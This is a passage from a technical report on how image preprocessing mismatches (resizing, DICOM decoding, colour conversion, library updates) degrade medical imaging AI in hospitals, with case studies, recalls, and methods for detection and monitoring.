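| OpenCV bicubic | 28.7% | 38.7% |
| scikit-image cubic, with antialiasing | 34.0% | 44.0% |

Scikit-image's result shows that antialiasing doesn't guarantee consistency. When the library shrinks an image by a factor of k, its default blur has a standard deviation of (k − 1) / 2 pixels. Shrinking an image eightfold in one step gives a blur of about 3.5 original pixels, while doing it in five smaller steps gives a combined blur of about 1.8. The five-step image is sharper, even though both images are the same size and came from the same function.

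The audit compared different resizing routes within each library, not one library with another, and counted changed predictions rather than errors. Random noise of the same overall size as the resizing differences usually changed at least as many predictions, so the networks were not unusually sensitive to resizing.

### A medical model with its own resizing instruction

Google's *MedSigLIP* is a 2025 network that converts medical images and text into numerical representations. According to its documentation, developers who want to reproduce Google's evaluation results should resize images with TensorFlow's bilinear resize function, with antialiasing turned off, to match the code library used in the evaluations. Otherwise, they can use the default image processor in Transformers, a popular library for running pretrained models. That processor resizes images with PIL instead.

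Both routes return 448 × 448 pixels, but the images differ because PIL always applies antialiasing in bilinear mode. For a 2,688 × 2,688 X-ray, each output pixel covers 36 original pixels. The recommended function uses four of them, while PIL uses all 36. Google's sample code also drops the decimals from the resized pixel values, whereas PIL rounds to the nearest whole number.

The documentation gives an average AUC of 0.844 for chest X-ray findings but no score for the default processor. Since Google permits both routes, the difference may be small for most images. A developer could still create a mismatch by training a classifier on MedSigLIP's output with one route and deploying it with the other. The effect would probably be greatest for small or faint findings in large images.

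### Updates that change the array

Updating a library can have the same effect as replacing it. In April 2019, scikit-image (2019) turned antialiasing on by default in version 0.15.0, so code that didn't specify the setting would produce smoother images after the update. The release also changed how the resize function treats the image's borders.

According to PyTorch, the resize function in older versions of TorchVision applied antialiasing by default to PIL images but not to tensors, PyTorch's own arrays. A developer could train a model on PNG files loaded as PIL images, deploy it on tensors made from DICOM files, and get a mismatch even with the same function and version. PyTorch later turned antialiasing on by default for both types and listed this among its breaking changes. The update changed the input to any existing model trained on tensors with the old default.

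Some updates bring libraries closer together. PyTorch's *TorchVision 0.27 Release* adds Lanczos resizing with results that it describes as equivalent to PIL's.

Colour conversion has caused more visible problems. DICOM files can store colour images, such as ultrasound, as brightness and chroma (YCbCr) instead of red, green and blue (RGB). Version 3.0 of pydicom, a Python library for reading DICOM files, began converting such images to RGB by default, so older code that did its own conversion could convert them a second time. With PIL's formula, a second conversion turns black into a medium green (0, 135, 0) and white into magenta (255, 121, 255). Developers can avoid this by turning off pydicom's default conversion.

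In *Problem writing dicom file after decompression*, a user reported that ultrasound images began to appear green after an update to pydicom 2.x. Converting the colours twice would explain this, but the report doesn't establish the cause. Anyone looking at the images would notice the fault, but an AI tool could process them without raising an error.

A missing colour conversion can be harder to notice. ITK, a widely used toolkit for medical images, used to load some YCbCr images without converting them to RGB, which one of its developers came to regard as a bug. When a program requested one of these images in greyscale, ITK combined the three channels as if they were red, green and blue, with weights of about 0.21, 0.72 and 0.07. In a colourless ultrasound image, both chroma values are 128, so black became 101 and white became 155. The image still looked like an ordinary grey image, but had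 about a fifth of its original contrast.

Installing another package can change which decoder pydicom uses, even if nobody updates pydicom or edits the code that calls it. MONAI's *Version 3.5.0* (2026) describes a GPU decoder that pydicom tries first for certain compressed files while the application is running. The release changed the decoder's colour conversion so that its pixels match those from pydicom's existing decoders.

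File conversion can also discard values without an error. Pillow used to clip 32-bit integer images when saving them as PNG, which holds at most 16 bits per channel. PNG cannot store negative numbers, so clipping a CT slice in Hounsfield units would set air, lung and fat to 0, the value of water. Pillow's developers have since deprecated this behaviour and recommend in the release notes that users convert images explicitly before saving.

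Bug fixes can change arrays too. Version 3.0.1 of pydicom corrected the decoding of some images with one bit per pixel, a format suited to masks that label an organ or tumour. The bug affected files in which a new frame started partway through a byte. If a developer had trained a network on misread masks, the corrected version would produce arrays that the network had never received. Keeping the old version would keep the arrays consistent with training but leave them wrong, so the developer would need to correct the masks and retrain the network.

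## What cases are documented in hospital deployments?

Hospitals have published few accounts of preprocessing mismatches, and only one, from a children's hospital in Toronto, seems to give the size of the effect. The other evidence consists of brief mentions, deployments in which accuracy fell for several possible reasons, and recalls of non-AI software that displays or measures scans.

### Different PyTorch libraries on one platform

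PACS-AI, the open platform that runs the Montreal Heart Institute's heart models, operates at six Canadian centres. Kadoury and colleagues found that model performance varied between PyTorch libraries because some processed the images differently. They don't name the libraries, models or processing step, or say how much performance changed. One possible cause is that antialiasing defaults differ between versions of TorchVision.

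The developers now ship each model in a versioned container, a package of the model and the libraries it needs, so that every hospital runs the same code. Each container also includes 10 benchmark exams. Before a centre starts using the model, it has to reproduce the developers' predictions on these exams.

Ten exams should be enough to reveal a fault that substantially changes every image, but they could easily miss one that affects only some scans. If software misreads the headers of 5% of scans, the chance that ten randomly chosen exams include an affected one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The exams also come with the container, so they may not include unusual header values that a particular hospital's scanners produce.

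Only the Montreal and Ottawa heart institutes have reported running models on new patients as part of routine care. The other four centres mainly use the platform to analyse old scans, so they have had less opportunity to notice a fault in live use.

An audit of the platform's models also found that the echocardiography packages lacked necessary files, one model's fact sheet listed the wrong type of scan, and several trained weight files were missing. None of the affected models had displayed results to clinicians.

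Clinicians' feedback is rarely enough to tell whether preprocessing caused a problem. Of the 140 negative ratings at the Montreal Heart Institute, 41 were for a missed finding, 33 for a disagreement over a measurement, and 19 for the wrong series or the wrong side of the body. A preprocessing mismatch could cause any of these problems, but so could a model error on correct input.

### A kidney model that fell to chance

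The clearest case comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a network that uses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. In the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020, the network processed new patients' images in real time, but the clinicians treating them didn't see its predictions.

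The network's AUC was 0.90 on test images from the original collection but 0.50, no better than guessing, on 523 kidneys in the silent trial. At the chosen threshold, it classified every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not (sensitivity 100%, specificity 0%).

The researchers suspected three differences between the training and trial data:

- The infants in the trial were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61.
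- More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% instead of 36%.
- The training images were processed JPEG files, while the trial images were PNG files, some of them unprocessed.

Giving the network each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. Putting the PNG files through the same preprocessing steps as the training images didn't solve the problem. Adding a step that saved the processed images as JPEG files and reloaded them raised the AUC to 0.84 with images alone and to 0.85 with age and side included.

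The patients were the same before and after the images were re-saved, so their age or disease can't explain the improvement. The change in file handling recovered 0.34 of the 0.40 drop in AUC. The younger patients may account for some of the remaining 0.06.

It is less clear why re-saving the images worked, and Kwong and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Loss of detail from JPEG compression is unlikely to be the cause, since far heavier compression had much smaller effects in the mammogram experiments. The trial images still looked different from the training images after the same cropping and normalization, so their brightness or contrast may have differed. The file format may also have mattered, because PNG files can hold 16-bit values or an extra transparency channel, and saving as an ordinary JPEG removes both.

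They then retrained the network on the original and trial images together. In a second silent trial, its AUC was 0.92 with images alone and 0.91 with age and side added. In the abstract, they attribute the recovery to correcting all three differences, but the results suggest that file handling accounted for nearly all of it.

No clinician acted on the wrong predictions. In ordinary use, doctors would probably soon become suspicious of a tool that flagged every infant. A milder fault that lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.80 would be much harder to notice.

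The research continued after the fault was fixed. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes a clinical trial of the hospital's model, in which a clinician writes a treatment plan, then sees the model's prediction and can revise the plan. According to *AI Tool Transforms Hydronephrosis Diagnosis*, from Cincinnati Children's, Erdman has also led work on a hydronephrosis model that was more than 90% accurate across several North American hospitals.

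### An implant detector at the Mayo Clinic

Testing a model before deployment can also reveal problems unrelated to preprocessing. *Pre-deployment assessment of an AI model to assist radiologists in chest X-ray* (White, Demirer and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at the Mayo Clinic of a system that finds small implants, such as wireless pacemakers and heart monitors, on chest X-rays. Staff need to know about these implants before an MRI scan because some are unsafe in the scanner. The paper reports no difference in image handling between development and the clinic.

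One problem was that new devices had come onto the market. The system recognised nine types of implant, but the 150 X-rays in the first trial included nine implants of three newer types. It found all nine of these implants but labelled them as older types with the same MRI safety level. The researchers added 351 X-rays to the development data and retrained the system to recognise 12 types. In a second trial, it correctly labelled 13 of 14 implants of the new types.

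The other problem was in the display, where the system often drew several overlapping boxes with the same label around one implant. In 63 of the 100 X-rays in the second trial, it drew 1 to 17 unnecessary boxes. The researchers changed the viewer to show only the most probable box for each implant.

The system found every implant in both trials, but this is weak evidence that the preprocessing matched. The developers had lowered the detection threshold to 0.00002 to avoid missing any implants. In the first trial, the detection stage drew 682 boxes for 101 implants, and a later stage removed most of the false ones. At that threshold, the system might have found every implant even if a mismatch had considerably lowered its scores.

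The accuracy of the type labels is more informative. For implant types the system had been trained to recognise, accuracy fell from 98.9% in development testing to 94.6% in the first trial. After retraining, it fell from 99.5% to 95% in the second. White and colleagues attribute most of the errors on known types to poor image quality. A severe mismatch therefore seems unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

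### Why a drop in accuracy is hard to attribute

A larger drop in performance at a Vietnamese hospital shows how difficult it can be to identify the cause. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) evaluates VinDr-CXR, which separates normal from abnormal chest X-rays. The system's F1 score was 0.831 on the developers' validation images but 0.653 on 6,285 examinations at Phu Tho General Hospital in the last two months of 2020. None of the training images came from that hospital.

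Part of the drop comes from the mix of cases. Abnormal X-rays made up 48.4% of the training set but only 27.9% of the hospital's examinations. F1 depends on this share even if the network is equally good at recognising normal and abnormal images in both places. If p is the share of abnormal images, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity, then

F1 = 2ps / (ps + p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

At the hospital, sensitivity was 68.6% and specificity was 83.9%, which gives the reported F1 of 0.653. At the same sensitivity and specificity, F1 would be 0.74 if 48.4% of the images were abnormal. If the validation images had the same share of abnormal cases as the training images, the difference in case mix would account for about 0.09 of the 0.18 drop in F1.

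Several other changes could explain the rest. The training images came from both computed and digital radiography, while the hospital used only digital radiography. Many of the missed cases were rib or collarbone fractures, which appeared in only 0.46% of the training images.

The reference labels were also produced differently. Radiologists had labelled the development images for training and testing. At the hospital, a program labelled examinations from the radiologists' routine reports, counting an examination as normal only if the report contained a standard phrase for each of four regions of the chest. A typing error or unusual wording could therefore make a normal examination count as abnormal, and the network's correct answer would count as a miss. The radiologists who wrote the reports may also have had clinical information that the network lacked.

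It is unclear whether preprocessing was a cause. The hospital's images passed through an adapter that connected the PACS to the AI system, and staff had to anonymize the files before sending them to the AI server. Either step could have changed the pixels or removed header fields, but the study did not test this. Doing so would have required running the same X-rays through both the development and hospital pipelines.

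The Toronto researchers faced a similar problem because the patients' ages and the file format had changed together. They separated the causes by changing the file handling while keeping the patients the same.

The timing of a change can also help identify its cause. The mammography tool described earlier changed its behaviour after an image processing upgrade, so the upgrade was an obvious possible cause. VinDr-CXR had no earlier period of use at Phu Tho for comparison.

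### Recalls of software that displays and measures scans

Recall notices describe errors in orientation, scaling and conversion, but the confirmed cases involve image viewers and measurement software, not AI. In a recall, the manufacturer may correct the software or warn customers about the conditions that cause the fault, rather than remove the product from use.

EchoPixel, which makes software for viewing scans in three dimensions, has issued two notices about orientation. In February 2018, it told customers that some versions of its viewer could display imported ultrasound volumes in the wrong orientation, and that they should not use those versions with certain three-dimensional ultrasound files. The FDA record lists misdiagnosis and incorrect surgical plans as possible consequences.

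The later EchoPixel notice, from 2025 or 2026, concerns enhanced multi-frame DICOM files. According to the FDA record, the viewer could confuse left with right, top with bottom, or front with back, which could also make measurements inaccurate. An enhanced multi-frame file holds many slices and stores their positions in a different part of the header than older, single-slice files do. Software that reads the older format correctly can therefore misplace slices in the newer one.

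In February 2025, Intelerad began recalling its IntelePACS Image Fusion Module (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall IntelePACS Image fusion module*, 2025). The software miscalculated standardized uptake values (SUVs) for PET scans made on days when the clocks changed for daylight saving time, which could lead to a wrong diagnosis, according to RecallCheck's copy of the notice, *IntelePACS (Image Fusion Module)*.

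The notice does not give the size of the error. If the software misjudged the time since injection by one hour, the SUV for a fluorine-18 tracer would be about 46% too high or 32% too low. Tests with scans from any other day of the year would have produced correct values.

Two more recalls concern measurements of length. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-2767-2026* reproduces a 2026 notice about 3mensio, a program for measuring the heart and blood vessels. Some users could get measurements 0.8% to 34.4% too large on three-dimensional Philips heart ultrasound with colour Doppler data, which shows blood flow. At the upper end, a structure 25 mm across could measure almost 34 mm. The effect resembles an error in voxel spacing, but the notice does not identify the cause.

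The other length error was in Intelerad's InteleShare viewer. RecallCheck's *Intelerad InteleShare software, with ProViewer component* (2025) describes a November 2025 notice that lengths could be wrong if a user displayed a scan in a different plane and then rotated it by hand. The fault arises in the viewer, so it would not affect an AI tool that reads the stored scan directly.

The EchoPixel and IntelePACS recalls are more relevant to AI because an AI tool may need the same orientation and time fields, and its developers could make the same mistakes in reading them.

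Issue trackers provide similar evidence about the libraries that AI tools use. Earlier examples include Orthanc's treatment of inverted X-rays and the green ultrasound images reported after a pydicom update. These reports show that the faults reached working software, but none identifies a patient who received a wrong AI result. No published recall of an AI product seems to name a preprocessing mismatch as the cause.

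### Why the frequency is unknown

Nobody has published the number of AI installations checked for mismatches, or the number found to have one, for a representative group of hospitals, so it is not known how often mismatches occur. The Toronto and PACS-AI teams found faults and the Mayo team reported none, but two out of three is not a meaningful rate, because teams are more likely to publish when they find an interesting fault and installations that nobody checks go unreported.

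Obvious failures are much easier to count than silent ones. PACS-AI records every job it rejects, but it would still have counted a job as completed if the image had been wrongly scaled.

Many mismatches probably go unpublished because developers find them during installation and treat them as ordinary bugs. Once the model reproduces the expected results, they may see little left to report. Kadoury and colleagues mention their library problem only briefly, in a paper about running the whole platform. Companies also have commercial reasons not to publicise faults in their products.

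Recall systems may miss mismatches between two products. For example, a PACS might be set to send compressed copies of X-rays to an AI tool trained on the originals. Each product might work as its manufacturer intended, so neither company would have an obvious defect to correct. The hospital could change the setting without notifying a regulator.

Even published cases can be hard to find by searching for preprocessing errors, because the sources describe them in other terms. Kwong and colleagues discuss the file format under "dataset drift", alongside changes in the patients' ages. The FDA's records list the cause of one EchoPixel orientation fault as "device design" and the other as "software design".

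The published cases probably also overrepresent large effects. A fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.50 is hard to overlook, but a small loss can be mistaken for normal variation. If a hospital checks a model on 100 patients with a disease and measures a sensitivity of 90%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 percentage points in each direction. A mismatch that lowered sensitivity by 3 points would probably go unnoticed, even if the hospital knew the correct diagnosis for every patient.

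## How can a preprocessing mismatch be detected?

The most direct method is a paired comparison, in which a tester runs the same stored scans through the developer's pipeline and the hospital's and compares the results. Both pipelines start from the same scan x, so a difference between g(x) and h(x) cannot come from the scanner or the patient. The test needs no diagnoses, because it compares the pipelines only with each other.

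### Running both pipelines on the same scans

A full comparison goes as follows:

1. Save the scans exactly as the AI tool receives them from the PACS.
2. Run each scan through both pipelines and save the array after every step.
3. Compare the arrays in order and find the first step at which they differ.
4. Feed the developer's array from that step into the hospital's next step and continue, in case there is another fault further on.
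5. Run the same trained network on both final arrays and compare the scores.
6. Apply the clinical threshold and count the patients whose result changes.

The comparison will miss lossy compression if the PACS sends compressed copies to the AI tool but the tester takes the originals from the archive. To detect altered files, Nikolov and colleagues recommend checksums such as SHA-256, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. If the checksums of the archived and received files match, the files are almost certainly identical. If they differ, the tester has to compare the decoded pixels, because lossless compression or a corrected patient name changes the checksum without changing the pixels.

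The pattern of the differences often points to the cause:

| Difference between the arrays | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Every CT value is off by 1,024 | Intercept left out or added twice |
| Negative CT values are too high by 65,536 | Signed values read as unsigned |
| Each pair of X-ray values adds up to 4,095 | Inverted 12-bit image |
| The arrays match after reversing one axis | Reversed slice order or flipped image |
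| The differences lie mostly along edges | Different interpolation or antialiasing |

Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXray*, automated this kind of comparison for AI models on mobile phones. Their software records the output of each step on the phone, replays the same data through a reference pipeline on a workstation, and calculates

normalized error = root-mean-square difference / (max − min),

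where max and min are the largest and smallest values in the step's output. A jump in this error shows where to look. The software can then test a likely explanation, for instance by swapping the red and blue channels of one array and checking whether the two now match.

Qiu and colleagues introduced common faults one at a time into several image classifiers to measure their effect on accuracy. A different resizing method changed accuracy by 1–3%, the wrong channel order lowered it by 7–19%, and the wrong normalization range lowered it by up to 20%. Rotating the image by 90° lowered it by 21–39%. The classifiers were older networks for everyday photographs, so these figures don't apply to medical products, but users would hardly notice a loss of 1–3% without a paired comparison.

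If the final arrays match but the scores don't, the tester can continue the comparison layer by layer inside the network. Qiu and colleagues did this with reduced-precision versions of two MobileNet classifiers, whose accuracy had fallen to 0% on a phone. The error jumped at particular layers, which led them to two previously unknown bugs in TensorFlow's software for phones.

Hospitals can run a simpler check that compares only the outputs. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists for UK hospitals, describes an audit in which staff compared a lung nodule tool's results on the same CT scans before and after an update. The two versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The audit didn't show whether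 the preprocessing or the network had changed, because staff would have needed the arrays from each step to tell.

Those arrays can be hard to get. Qiu and colleagues note that app developers often have no access to the original pipeline and write their own reference from scratch. If they make the same wrong assumption in the reference and the app, the two will match even though both differ from training. A hospital with a commercial product has the same problem, since it usually can't run the vendor's training code.

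### Setting tolerances

Some steps should give identical output in development and deployment. Two correct decoders return the same whole numbers from a losslessly compressed file, and reordering slices doesn't change any values. Resampling and normalization produce decimals, which can differ slightly between processors, so the tester needs a tolerance when comparing them.

A tolerance set on the average difference across all pixels can miss a small mismatch that changes the result. Suppose the developer's and the hospital's pipelines each reduce the same mammogram to 224 × 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, and the outputs differ only in a 4 × 4 patch, which is brighter by 0.3 in the hospital's version. The mean difference is 16 × 0.3 / 50,176, or about 0.0001, which is about a fortieth of one grey level in an 8-bit image. But the patch might be a calcification that the developer's pipeline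 blurred. If the brighter patch raises the cancer score from 0.49 to 0.51 and the threshold is 0.50, the result changes from negative to positive.

The largest difference, 0.3, would reveal this fault. But a strict limit on the largest difference would cause false alarms, because a small change in interpolation can produce large differences at a few sharp edges without affecting the score. It makes sense to record both the mean and largest differences and judge their importance from the scores.

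Counting changed decisions can also miss a mismatch. Suppose a mismatch raises every score by 0.02, which pushes 2% of patients over the decision threshold. In a test on 20 random scans, the chance of seeing no changed decisions is 0.98^20, or about 67%, but the rise of 0.02 in all 20 scores would be obvious.

For measurements, the tolerance depends on how doctors use them. *EASE* describes a system that measures the volume of low-grade brain tumours. Each updated version of the software reprocesses the same 20 scans, and the hospital can install it if the outlines are unchanged. If they have changed, an expert has to check them again. The protocol treats a volume difference of more than 25% in any accepted outline as substantial. That limit would be too loose without the expert's check, because an update that made every tumour measure 20% larger could look like growth in a patient whose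 earlier scan was processed by the old version.

### Choosing reference cases

The 20 scans in EASE are an example of reference cases, a fixed set of scans with known correct outputs and, ideally, known correct arrays. *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, a paper on quality assurance, recommends that manufacturers supply reference datasets with expected results and tolerance limits for both installation and upgrades. *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, by Barati, Duan and colleagues, recommends that hospitals also keep their own benchmark datasets.

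A hospital needs its own cases because a manufacturer's set may not include the file types in its archive. Random selection is unreliable for a set as small as PACS-AI's 10 exams, which would have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing a file type that makes up 5% of the archive. The hospital would need 59 random cases for a 95% chance of including at least one such file, or 299 if the type made up only 1% of the archive.

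Deliberate selection is much more efficient. If an archive had 20 file types of equal size, 20 well-chosen cases would cover all of them, while random selection would need about 117 cases for a 95% chance of doing so. A hospital can list its file types by searching the DICOM headers for the fields that have caused trouble in the past:

- the compression format and bit depth
- the photometric interpretation and whether the values are signed
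- the rescale slope and intercept, including unusual or missing values
- the pixel spacing and the distance between slices
- the scanner's manufacturer and software version
- single-slice or multi-frame storage

The set should also include patients with scores near the threshold, because their results are the most likely to change. All 20 EASE scans were follow-up scans of patients who had had surgery for one type of tumour. They suit that system's purpose but might not reveal a fault that affects scans taken before surgery.

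Anonymization can make a reference case less useful by removing private header fields, which can include MRI scaling factors. The scan then no longer tests whether the pipeline reads those fields correctly. A hospital could avoid this by running the developer's pipeline on its own computers, where the scans can keep their original headers.

A new scanner or software update can introduce header values that are missing from even a well-chosen set of cases, so the hospital has to add cases when its equipment changes.

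### Checks on headers and pixel values

Automated checks can cover every incoming scan, including file types that the reference cases lack. Nikolov and colleagues describe such checks for research datasets, and a hospital could run many of the same ones before its AI tools:

- Pixel spacing should contain two numbers, one for rows and one for columns.
- The distance between slices should not vary by more than 10% within a series.
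- Slice thickness should be plausible. An abdominal CT normally has slices of about 1.5 mm, so 1,500 mm is suspicious.
- CT values should lie roughly between −1000 and +3000 HU.
- A mammogram should have no values beyond the detector's bit depth.
- A slice should not have the same value everywhere, which may mean that it is a mask and not a scan.

They also suggest calculating each image's mean and standard deviation and flagging those outside the usual range for the scanner.

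The CT range check would flag air at 64,536, which results from reading signed values as unsigned, and air at −2024 HU, which results from adding the intercept twice. It would miss an omitted intercept, because air would then be 24, soft tissue 1064 and dense bone 2024, all within the permitted range. It would also falsely flag GE scans that were converted correctly but have padding at −3024 HU.

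A scan's darkest values can reveal an error in the conversion to Hounsfield units (HU). Most body CT scans include air around the patient, so these values should be close to −1000 HU once the software has excluded padding. A scan with a minimum of 24 would fail this check. The check has to run before windowing, because afterwards every value lies between 0 and 1 whether the conversion was right or wrong.

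Range checks can't detect a value that is wrong but plausible. A pixel spacing of 0.25 mm would pass even if the true spacing is 0.5 mm, and an inverted X-ray has the same possible range of pixel values as a correct one. Header checks also can't detect faults that arise later in the pipeline, such as resizing without antialiasing.

### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or in its performance. Monitoring software usually looks for it by comparing recent images or model outputs with an earlier set. One method, described in the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it does better than chance, the sets differ. Another is to use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and check whether new images are harder to reconstruct. According to the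 review, this can miss changes that hardly affect the reconstruction.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a preprocessing mismatch. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including changes to brightness, contrast, sharpness, rotation and resolution, and gave them to two trained networks. One monitor used the networks' internal representation of each image, and the other used only their outputs. With samples of 200 images, the internal monitor detected 97% of the changes and the output monitor detected 52%. Both gave false alarms on 3–7% of unaltered samples.

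Badea and colleagues also changed the networks' internal representation in ways that the last layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same. The internal monitor raised an alarm for all six of these changes, while the output monitor raised none. An alarm from the internal monitor therefore doesn't prove that predictions have become worse. It may still justify looking for a software fault, and Badea and colleagues list preprocessing among the things to investigate.

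The networks in the main experiment had AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. Two better networks gave a similar pattern. The internal monitor detected 57 of 60 combinations of network and change, and the output monitor detected 36. In all these tests, the change affected every image in the new sample. A fault in 5% of files would alter only about 10 images out of 200 and would be much harder to detect.

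Sample size was also a problem in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. The classifier's AUC stayed fairly stable during the first wave. A monitor that combined the images with the classifier's outputs detected the start and end of the wave, but with a delay.

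Kore and colleagues then changed the mix of patients artificially. With 4,000 images in each sample, the monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it didn't detect an increase in patients aged 65 or over until the increase reached 30%. It detected a 40% increase in male patients when each sample had 4,000 images, but not when each had 500. A hospital that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect 4,000.

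Other tests have detected sudden, large changes more easily:

- *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (2023) reports clear alarms when the X-ray manufacturer or the patients' ages changed, but only a borderline result when the images came from a different department. The network's AUC fell in all these cases.
- *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes a simulation with 100 images a day for two months. The monitor detected other types of X-ray among chest images, a change from adults to children, and a switch from one public collection to another.

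The switch between collections shows why it is hard to trace an alarm to its cause. The two collections come from different hospitals and patients, and their images were processed differently before release. The monitor detects a change but does not identify which of these differences caused it.

Monitoring outputs has a similar limitation. If a tool starts flagging 30% of patients instead of 20%, more patients may be ill, or the images may have changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) presents a method for telling these two explanations apart. But a new scanner and a software fault both change the images, so the hospital would still need a paired comparison to tell which one was responsible.

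The simplest monitors can find faults that occur before an image reaches a model. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 of its own algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Weekly run counts for two of them fell to zero. In one case, somebody had changed the description of an MRI series, so the routing software no longer recognised it. This failure was obvious once someone looked at the counts, but if the new description had sent the wrong series to the algorithm, the count could have stayed normal.

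### Mismatches present from the first day

A monitor can miss even a severe mismatch if the fault was there from the start. Suppose the hospital uses its first month of scans as the baseline, and the monitor compares newer scans with them after both sets have been preprocessed. If the preprocessing leaves out the intercept, it does so in both sets, and the monitor detects no change.

The usual definitions of drift don't cover a tool that has worked badly since installation. Kore and colleagues define drift as a difference between data from the same setting at different times, and the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* defines it as a gradual loss of performance.

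Using the training data as the baseline would make the fault visible, because the monitor would compare g(x_train) with h(x₁). But the hospital's patients and scanners also differ from those in training, so the monitor would probably raise an alarm even if the pipelines were identical. The Mayo team uses both kinds of baseline, with limits for scan settings and patient characteristics taken from development data and limits for run counts taken from earlier use. Its software raises an alert when a new scanner model appears or a setting falls outside the known range. These alerts depend on scan settings, not on the final arrays, so they wouldn't reveal a different resizing library.

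Reference cases are more useful here. A paired comparison at installation finds existing faults, and rerunning the same cases every week would find later ones. Because the scans stay the same, any change in the preprocessed array must come from the software or hardware. The weekly check would work even if a vendor or the hospital's IT department made an update without telling the radiologists.

### Silent trials

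In a silent trial, the scans take the same route as in normal use, but clinicians don't see the results. The trial can therefore reveal faults in the PACS connection or file export that a test with prepared files would miss.

In the Toronto hydronephrosis trial, the failure was obvious from the outputs, but finding the cause took longer. Kwong and colleagues adjusted for patient age and kidney side before they examined the file format. A paired comparison would probably have led them to the images sooner, if they could still have run the original training pipeline on the new scans.

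The trial also shows why decisions should be checked as well as AUC after a repair. Re-saving the images restored most of the lost AUC, but at the chosen threshold the network correctly classified only 26% of the unobstructed kidneys, compared with 69% in the original test. Retraining on images from both sources raised this to 52% in the second trial.

Silent trials usually need diagnoses to measure accuracy, and a short trial may include too few ill patients to measure it precisely. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (2021) describes a model that took chest X-rays directly from the PACS. In about a month, it processed 375 examinations, of which only 38 came from patients who deteriorated. If the model had identified 80% of those 38, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 67% to 93%.

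Patients who deteriorated made up 10.1% of these examinations but 20.3% of the earlier test set, so F1 would differ even with identical preprocessing. A hospital can avoid both this problem and the wait for diagnoses by saving the files from the silent trial and also running them through the developer's pipeline. This gives a paired comparison on real incoming scans.

### The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance

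*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes current monitoring as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends a more regular process in four steps:

1. Keep an inventory of AI tools, with the current software version and the year of its installation. UK regulations already require this for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation.
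2. Decide what to monitor, covering people (whether staff use the tool as intended), process (whether it receives all the relevant scans and returns results promptly) and product (whether its findings are accurate).
3. Collect data, including regular audits against a reference standard, the rate at which the AI and radiologists disagree, and results for different scanners and image processing software.
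4. Act on problems by contacting the vendor and reporting incidents to the regulator.

The college also advises hospitals to be particularly vigilant after changes to the model, the scanners or the image processing software. It cites a case like the mammography upgrade described earlier, in which an AI tool began to flag nearly 50% of examinations. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that a hospital can't always go back to the old version, so testing before such a change is safer than testing afterwards.

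In an example audit of a pneumothorax tool, staff first run the tool without showing its results and compare those results with the radiologists' reports. They then repeat the audit in live use. If the disagreement rate rises from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles, the guidance suggests reviewing the affected cases and monitoring more closely until the cause is known. With only 100 cases per cycle, a rise from 3 disagreements to 8 could easily be due to chance.

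A stable disagreement rate would not rule out a mismatch present from the start. If accuracy in the first audit fell well short of the vendor's published results, that might reveal such a mismatch, although differences between the two patient groups could also explain the gap. The guidance lists questions for suppliers, such as whether they revalidate performance after updates, but does not include requests for reference cases or preprocessing settings. A hospital that wants to run a paired comparison will have to request these itself.

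## Should developers fix the pipeline or train models to tolerate variation?

Developers can make the hospital's pipeline h identical to the training pipeline g, or they can train the network f so that f(h(x)) stays close to f(g(x)) for many pipelines h. Fixing the pipeline removes the mismatch, but only where the developer controls the software. Training for tolerance also handles some differences the developer can't control, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

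### Shipping the preprocessing with the model

The simplest way to keep the two pipelines identical is to ship the preprocessing code with the network. Developers put both in a versioned container and pin each library to an exact version. If a developer had pinned scikit-image before April 2019, the update that turned on antialiasing would not have affected the hospital's pipeline.

DeepNeuro was an early example of this approach in brain imaging. Beers and colleagues packaged trained networks in containers with their preprocessing steps, including DICOM conversion, bias field correction, alignment of the different MRI images and skull stripping. Users can choose how many of these steps to run, which helps a researcher whose scans are already skull-stripped. This choice also allows a mismatch, because a user who wrongly skips bias field correction still gets a valid array.

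A container preserves the code but doesn't make the settings easy to read. MONAI's bundle format helps by listing each transform and its settings in a configuration file, which an engineer can compare line by line with another pipeline. The bundle is a folder that also holds the trained weights and a metadata file with library versions and the expected input format. But the configuration file normally omits settings the developer left at their defaults. If a later library version changes one of those defaults, the same bundle can produce a different array, so the hospital also needs the library versions named in the metadata.

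### One code path from raw DICOM

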